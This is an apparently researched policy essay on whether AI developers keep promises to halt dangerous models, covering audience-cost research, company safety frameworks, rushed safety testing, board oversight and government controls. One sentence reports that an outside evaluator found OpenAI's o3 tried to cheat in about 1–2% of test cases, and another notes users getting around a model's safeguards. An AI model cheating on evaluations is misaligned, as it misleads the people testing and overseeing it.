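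A developer that releases a model after promising not to most resembles the president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then used force. Respondents punished that president less than the one who made an empty threat, and an explanation could remove nearly all of the penalty. Even this smaller penalty may not be reliable. When *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in 2021, respondents punished empty threats but not broken promises to stay out.

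A developer's promise to halt differs somewhat from a state's promise to stay out of a conflict, because safety frameworks often specify a trigger, as threats do. Levy and colleagues suggest that an explicit trigger makes a broken commitment easier to recognise. Breaking a precise promise to halt might therefore bring a heavier penalty than the experiments on staying out imply.

Leaders who break a promise can lose credibility as well as approval. Breaking the promise to stay out raised the share of people who called the president incompetent by only 8 points, but it raised the share who thought other countries would doubt future American promises by more than 30 points. Citing new information reduced the second effect only modestly. A developer might similarly keep its customers after breaking a promise but find that officials and competitors no longer believe what it says.

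A developer's promise to stop will influence competitors only if they expect the developer to be penalized for breaking it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader threatening a US military base and then doing nothing. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 points lower than if the leader had made no threat. They expected about the same penalty for a dictator as for an elected leader, so people may believe in audience costs even where the public has no formal way to impose them. The respondents were ordinary citizens, though, and rival executives would probably consider more carefully who could punish a founder.

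### Why real crises look different

Respondents in experiments learn exactly what the leader promised, but real leaders are rarely so clear. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) searched crises since 1945 for audience costs and found hardly any. Leaders preferred vague warnings that kept their options open, and citizens cared more about the policy than about whether it matched an earlier statement. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

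The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 from crises between great powers. He argued that leaders avoided making commitments that would be hard to back out of, and that opponents took little notice when they did make them. Slantchev (2012) replied in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* that leaders would not bother to avoid clear threats if breaking them did no harm. He pointed to one of Trachtenberg's own cases, the Moroccan crisis of 1911, in which the German foreign minister stirred up nationalist feeling and the government suffered heavy political damage for settling.

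Neither side disputes that vague threats are easier to abandon. A vague safety policy may even be a sign that executives expect people to hold them to a clear one.

Snyder and Borghard's point about policy also suggests that people who want a model released will probably forgive a developer for breaking a promise to halt it, while people who think the model dangerous would object to the release even without a promise. The promise matters only if it adds to opponents' anger or persuades someone undecided.

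### When states leave alliances and organisations

States keep most of their formal commitments, at least when these are specific. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) checked what each alliance treaty required and found that states honoured their obligations about 75% of the time. An earlier study suggested that allies fought alongside one another in only about a quarter of wars, but many of the apparent betrayals involved wars that the treaty did not cover.

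In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) found that nondemocratic states were more likely to end alliances early after a new leader came to power with support from different groups in society than the previous leader. Such changes had less effect in democracies. This is consistent with the idea that domestic institutions can hold a new leader to an old promise, but it may also be that democracies make alliances that a wider range of their politicians support.

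Leaving an international organisation is rarer. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945, or roughly three a year. States were more likely to leave when their foreign-policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when other states had left. Nationalist governments were not the main cause.

Treaties often require a state to give notice before it withdraws. The United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but still had to give six months' notice before leaving in 2019. Congress, allies and Russia therefore had time to respond. An AI developer can rewrite its own safety policy without asking other companies or giving them time to react.

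### What AI developers promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. In their own frameworks, the companies made narrower promises and left room to change them if competitors behaved differently.

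| Framework | When it would halt | Room to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | At the Critical level it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards | "We may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It would pause training or restrict a model if it could not provide the required safeguards or an adequate substitute | It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones |
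| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" | A 2025 revision said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |

OpenAI's adjustment clause commits it to first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. These conditions make it harder to lower a standard secretly, but each company decides for itself whether it has met them.

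Stelling and colleagues warned that companies that measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together. If one company lowers its safeguards, a second can do the same, arguing that this adds little further risk, and a third can then point to both, without any of them breaking its promise as written.

### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

The best-known test of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025). It scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about promises they made in 2023 on subjects such as security, outside testing and public reporting. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they did not describe,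 but outsiders could not check whether they had kept the promise.

The 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until February 2025 to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues later found frameworks from only 12 of them, so eight had not kept even this easily verified promise. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, although thresholds for intolerable risk were central to the commitments. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test.

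Critics sometimes notice a possible breach. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and it kept the model on sale.

California has since made some broken promises punishable. Its SB 53 law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards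 only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop alone

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the model's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

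A much larger change followed on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to halt regardless of what its competitors did. According to Time magazine, the new version commits Anthropic to delaying development only if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping while competitors pressed on would not help anyone. The company instead promised regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

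The founders who made Anthropic's original promise were still in charge when the company revised it, so the change did not come from new leaders with different supporters, the cause that Leeds, Mattes and Vogel's study would suggest looking for. The founders' explanation is closer to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that states became more likely to leave an organisation when others did. Anthropic's policy required the board to approve any changes, and the board did not stop the revision.

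According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's S-1 filing that autumn, the company again told investors that it will slow the development of its most advanced models only if the whole industry does, though it will accept evaluators inside its offices. Anthropic also describes a plan to use AI to build better AI, and warns that it will lose to its competitors if the plan fails. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, but the public generally cannot sue over a revised safety policy, so Anthropic has a stronger legal reason to be accurate about its plans to compete than to keep a promise to stop.

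Safety researchers and the press criticised the February revision, but a measurable penalty is hard to find. Many people installed Claude that week because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, which could have hidden a loss of users unhappy about the revision. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, although its revenue still rose by 45% in those three months, and thezvi blamed the slowdown on stronger competing models and customers' concerns about data retention.

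Anthropic also made the revision openly and gave reasons for it before it had to halt work because of any model. Audience-cost experiments suggest that abandoning a commitment this way loses the least public support. Anthropic might have lost more if it had broken the old policy first and explained later.

### OpenAI's promise and Astra

OpenAI delayed Astra when it could not rule out Critical capabilities. This is the clearest case of a developer acting on a promise to halt. The company did not use its adjustment clause, even though it was competing closely with Anthropic.

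It is less certain how fully OpenAI kept the promise. The 2025 framework called for a halt until the company had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model, so it had not yet written the conditions for resuming. OpenAI wrote them when it was already under pressure to release the model, then judged that it had met them. It also continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. That is consistent with the framework if those controls were already adequate, but outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

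Fear of an audience cost may have contributed to the delay, since the framework was public and reporters would have noticed a Critical model released without a pause. But after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had good reasons to be careful even without a promise. No published threshold required OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, so developers evidently sometimes stop for reasons other than their promises. Astra was a fairly easy test because the delay was short. A promise to halt would be much harder to keep for a year while competitors released similar models.

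### How large is the penalty likely to be?

An audience can punish a broken promise only if it learns of the breach and rejects the developer's explanation. If *d* is the chance that it learns of the breach, *r* the chance that it then rejects the explanation, and *L* the loss it would impose, the expected penalty is *d* × *r* × *L*. With invented values of 0.5, 0.3 and $200 million, the penalty is $30 million, which is too little to make a developer accept the $50 million cost of halting in the earlier example.

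AI developers make their decisions in private, which keeps *d* low. Outsiders cannot see whether a company is still training a model it promised to pause, whereas voters can see whether troops have crossed a border. Anthropic was slow to disclose even the training pauses it made in 2026, and a company has less reason to disclose that it failed to pause when it should have.

Vague wording and new information keep *r* low. A developer can say that a threshold did not apply, that new tests showed the model to be safer, or that a competitor's release changed the balance of risk. The developer's own staff usually produce the evidence for these claims. In the experiments, by contrast, military experts supported the new information, and respondents had no reason to suspect that the president had selected the facts.

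A founder who breaks a public promise may lose little because few people can remove a founder. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, identified a free press and the rules for removing executives as important determinants of states' audience costs. AI developers face a free press, but those controlled by their founders lack comparable rules for removing executives.

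Employees may be able to hold an AI developer to a public promise to stop, even if other audiences cannot. Takei and colleagues note research finding that most kinds of autocracy can generate audience costs as high as those of democracies. In these regimes, the threat comes from powerful insiders who can act together against the leader. Senior researchers at an AI company are in a similar position because they know whether it kept its promise and can leave together. A promise to halt therefore binds a developer more when its staff believe in it than when they have come to think that stopping alone is pointless.

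More precise promises would raise the expected penalty. If a developer specified the test, the result that required a halt and the conditions for resuming, and an outside evaluator published the result, *d* and *r* might both reach 0.9. The expected penalty would be 0.9 × 0.9 × $200 million = $162 million, and the developer in the example would halt. But a company that foresaw this might refuse to make the promise, just as the leaders Snyder and Borghard studied avoided clear threats.

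## Do governance structures predict timing better than competition and law do?

No known study has tested whether AI developers with independent boards, trusts or safety committees delay or withdraw systems more often than other developers do. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' governance but did not compare the scores with release dates. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists the dates of 29 major releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, but uses them to study share prices.

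*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyzes release decisions by modeling a contest between attackers and defenders who both use AI to find software flaws. Each side works through several stages. A stage that succeeds with probability κ in each period takes 1/κ periods on average, and the expected total is the sum of these averages. Suppose every stage has a 50% chance of success per period. An attacker who needs two stages would take four periods on average, while a defender who needs three, because they must also distribute the repair, would take six. A developer can offset this disadvantage by giving defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

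A developer could reason this way under any kind of board. A fair comparison of governance structures therefore has to account for how dangerous each model was.

### Six developers are too few

OpenAI and Anthropic have independent bodies with a role in safety, and each held back a model in 2026. The other four large American developers have no such body, and none is publicly known to have held back a frontier model for safety reasons that year.

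| Developer | Independent body with a safety role | Frontier model held back for safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), board safety and risk committee | Mythos Preview |
| Google DeepMind | None known | None known |
| Meta | None known | None known |
| Microsoft | None known | None known |
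| xAI | None known | None known |

Six companies are too few to support much of a conclusion, even if the pattern is perfect. Suppose three of them had an independent committee and all three delayed a model, while none of the others did. There are (6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 20 ways to choose which three of six companies delay, so if committees made no difference, chance would produce this split 1 time in 20. This is the most one-sided result possible, yet it only just reaches the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

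The real pattern is weaker. Two of the six companies have such bodies, and the two that delay could be any of 15 possible pairs, so chance would produce the split in the table 1 time in 15.

Small changes in how we classify the companies weaken the evidence further. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver 90% for having a board risk committee responsible for AI safety, and gave no other company more than 25%. If OpenAI is the only one of the six with a proper committee, the probability that it would be one of the two companies that delayed just by chance is 1 in 3. We could also count delays for any reason, which would add Meta, because it reportedly postponed its Behemoth model in 2025 over poor performance. With three companies that delayed, the probability that both OpenAI and Anthropic would be among them just by chance is 1 in 5.

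OpenAI and Anthropic also had some of the most capable models in 2026, so they were likely to reach dangerous capabilities early, and both had disclosed serious incidents during testing. They may also announce delays that another company would keep quiet. Any of these factors, rather than governance, could explain the pattern, and there is no public record that the SSC or the trust ordered any of the delays in the table.

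### What a record without vetoes would show

Looking at releases instead of companies gives more data, but less than it might seem. Suppose OpenAI announced that its committee had reviewed 20 releases and vetoed none. If the committee vetoes a share *v* of releases and each decision is independent, the chance of seeing no vetoes is (1 − *v*)<sup>20</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when

*v* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 0.14.

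At 95% confidence, the true veto rate could still be as high as about 14%. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 releases without a veto, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299.

The releases are unlikely to be independent. GPT-6.2 Astra came from further training of the model behind GPT-6.1 Astra, and the same committee members may have considered both. Twenty closely related releases therefore provide less evidence about a committee than twenty unrelated ones would.

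### Launches brought forward and tests cut short

The evidence that competition changes release dates is more direct. *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters investigation published in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI officials had considered a March 2023 launch for a chat assistant, together with GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 they heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Sam Altman told staff to build a competing product as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later.

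If this account is right, a rumour about a competitor brought the launch forward by more than three months, while OpenAI's directors learned of the launch from social media. The account comes from four anonymous people, and both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and later said it had held the model back to do safety research. It launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT. Competition may have made further waiting seem pointless to Anthropic, though it didn't force the company to release first.

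Several reports describe companies shortening safety tests to meet a launch date. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal carried, that OpenAI's testers had fitted GPT-4o's evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week that spring, despite complaints from employees. Leaders had set a May launch date, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The tests were the first big chance to apply OpenAI's new safety framework.

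OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team said that a week was enough for the tests but the timing had been "squeezed". The team had arranged with executives that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. That plan made it easier to act on bad results, because executives could have kept their launch date. But the team had to warn the internal Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

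In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, as *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) noted. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) also cited competition from open-weight developers such as DeepSeek.

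A former employee criticised OpenAI for testing unfinished versions of models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI said that the versions were nearly identical and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Not every tester was so rushed. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date* reports that the outside evaluator METR had three weeks with o3 before its release and found that the model tried to cheat in roughly 1–2% of test cases. GPT-4 may also have needed more time because OpenAI had less experience with testing. The reports are good evidence that testing became shorter, but weaker evidence of how much competitors contributed to the change.

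### How close together do competitors release models?

Nobody appears to have published a systematic measure of the gaps between competitors' releases in 2026, but some were very short. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other, according to IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI*. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI followed within hours with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

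The September launches came days after Dario Amodei and Altman both called for the industry to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, noted that these were cheaper versions of existing models, not major advances, so the launches did not directly contradict the call. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 had undergone its most rigorous alignment testing so far and that outside groups had evaluated it. But the companies were in a price war, and Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* reported that both were under pressure to earn returns on huge investments.

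Two companies can launch on the same day by chance. Suppose each makes 12 announcements a year, on random days among 250 working days. They would share an average of 12 × 12 ÷ 250 ≈ 0.58 days a year, with at least one shared day in about 44% of years and two or more in about 11%. A gap of less than an hour is stronger evidence that one company was waiting for the other, unless both usually make announcements at the same time of day.

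Companies may also be timing releases by the same calendar. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a burst of Chinese releases around the Lunar New Year in February 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5, and several American releases at about the same time. The paper interprets this as implicit coordination, in which each company expects the others to launch during the holiday. But a company that wanted to reach people during the holiday would choose the same dates even if it had no competitors.

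OpenAI delayed Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra during the same rivalry, so competition doesn't always lead companies to release models quickly. It may therefore explain why companies hurry in general better than why they hold back a particular model.

### What governments can stop

The US government mostly relies on voluntary reviews. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test models before release. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models before public release*, but it had no permanent legal standing.

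President Trump extended this approach in an executive order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before sharing it with other trusted partners. An early draft allowed up to 90 days, and companies wanted 14, according to *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (Geo News, 2026). The order states that nothing in the section setting up the framework authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

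Officials soon used a different legal power, export controls, to stop a model. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Within days, after reports that users could get around those safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using it. The company had 90 minutes to comply and disabled access to the most powerful version, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. By September, Anthropic was offering a successor, Fable 5.1.

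This is the clearest known case of an outside authority changing the availability of a frontier model, because officials issued a dated order and the company complied at once. The withdrawal happened faster than any that followed public criticism. Because it was ordered, it is not evidence of how Anthropic's board or trust would have responded to the same reports.

The government's requests may also be hard to refuse. On 26 June, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and would approve access customer by customer. According to NDTV Profit, Altman later confirmed that officials had reviewed Astra too, saying the process was voluntary "but we of course did it". OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing its delay. Even if the government did not cause the delay, its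 review may have affected how long the delay lasted.

Outsiders can't check this because the administration finalised the framework in August without disclosing its contents, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) argued that it amounted to licensing in practice. A developer that has seen the government shut off Fable 5 has a strong reason to accept a request, regardless of the order's wording on licences.

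On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they also agreed that an independent committee of each board would receive the reports and ensure that the company fixed any problems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

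The companies later agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. He also described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

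American states have gone further on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Pillsbury noted in June that a draft federal bill would temporarily override some state AI laws.

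| Measure | What developers do | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Voluntarily submit models for testing | No |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntarily give early access for up to 30 days | No, but companies may find requests hard to refuse |
| Export controls | Block foreign users when ordered to | In effect, as with Fable 5 |
| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, audits and board committees | No |
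| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and report incidents | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework and report incidents | No, but the state can seek fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework and, from 2028, undergo audits | No |
| EU AI Act | Test the most powerful models, report incidents and explain why release is acceptable | Yes, the European Commission can require a withdrawal |

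Fines under the state laws are small compared with the cost of a delay. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the law to apply, earns about $1.4 million a day, so that fine is less than one day's revenue.

The European Union can impose larger penalties. Its AI Act allows the Commission to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is not known to have used these powers to stop a frontier model. Developers may still have delayed European launches to avoid a dispute, but such delays would show the effect of the law rather than of the company's governance.

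Export controls therefore have the clearest effect on a single deployment, and competition has the best-documented influence on launch dates. This does not show that boards matter less, because a board committee can delay a model without anyone outside the company finding out. Government orders, by contrast, often become public, and former employees may tell reporters about a rushed launch.

### The data a real test would need

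To test this, researchers would need to follow every proposed release from the day executives first set a date, including those that went ahead unchanged and those the company abandoned. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers record, before acting on each decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it, and then record what happened afterwards. These records would provide much of the data, but comparing timing would also require information about competitors, governments and the danger of each model.

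| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| First proposed release date and every change to it | Reveals delays that the company never announced |
| Each objection, with its date, source and reason | Shows whether the objection came before the change |
| Who made the decision, and who could overrule it | Separates a committee's decisions from executives' |
| Outcome: unchanged, altered, delayed or abandoned | Includes changes that a count of vetoes would miss |
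| Severity of the risk | Separates strict oversight from a dangerous model |
| Competitors' expected release dates | Measures the pressure executives felt at the time |
| Government requests and orders | Separates oversight inside the company from outside pressure |
| Time spent building and checking the model | Reveals whether the company cut testing short |

When a developer launches depends more on when it expects competitors to launch than on when they actually do. OpenAI reportedly hurried ChatGPT's release because of a rumour about Claude, which came out months later, so a list of actual launch dates would make it look as if ChatGPT had faced no immediate competition. Researchers would need messages or plans from the time, because executives may later misremember what they expected.

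The severity ratings should come from outside experts who don't know what the company decided. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers treat a risk threshold as a reason not to release a model, while others treat it as a signal to add safeguards. Two companies could therefore give the same model different ratings.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an independent supervisor measure how long a company takes to build each model and how long a team with full access takes to check it. A separate independent body would define in advance what counts as a complete check, so that the company couldn't declare the work finished just because the launch date had arrived. A long check can still be poor, but a sudden drop in checking time before a competitor's launch would be good evidence of commercial pressure.

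With these records, researchers could model *h*(*t*), the hazard rate of release in week *t*:

*h*(*t*) = *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) × exp(*aC* + *bR* + *cS* + *dG*)

Here *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the rate for a model with none of the listed influences. *C* is 1 if the company has an independent committee and 0 otherwise; *R* is 1 if executives expect a competitor's launch within a month; *S* is the severity of the risk; and *G* is 1 if a government has asked for a delay. If exp(*a*) were 0.8, a company with a committee would be 20% less likely to release a waiting model in any given week, other things being equal. Comparing *a* with *b* and *d* would show whether governance predicts timing better than competition or government pressure does.

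The test would need many releases. If developers without a committee delayed 10% of releases and those with one delayed 20%, researchers would need about 200 releases from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six developers each making ten major releases a year would take almost seven years to produce 400. If committees raised the delay rate from 10% to 40%, about 30 releases from each group would be enough. Both sample sizes assume that releases are independent, and collecting more would not change the fact that they came from only six companies.

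Studying changes within a company would help isolate the effect of governance, because the company's founders and culture mostly stay the same when a new committee starts work. Google, Meta and xAI are due to set up board committees under the Accord at about the same time, so researchers could compare each company's releases before and after, using Microsoft as a reference. But the auditors will start at about the same time as the committees, so it would be hard to tell which of them caused any change.

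Developers are unlikely to publish internal objections to a model they are still selling. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving the full record to a supervisor and publishing a summary that leaves out the names of employees who objected. The external auditors could do the same job for a study of timing, but the Accord does not require them to collect this information.
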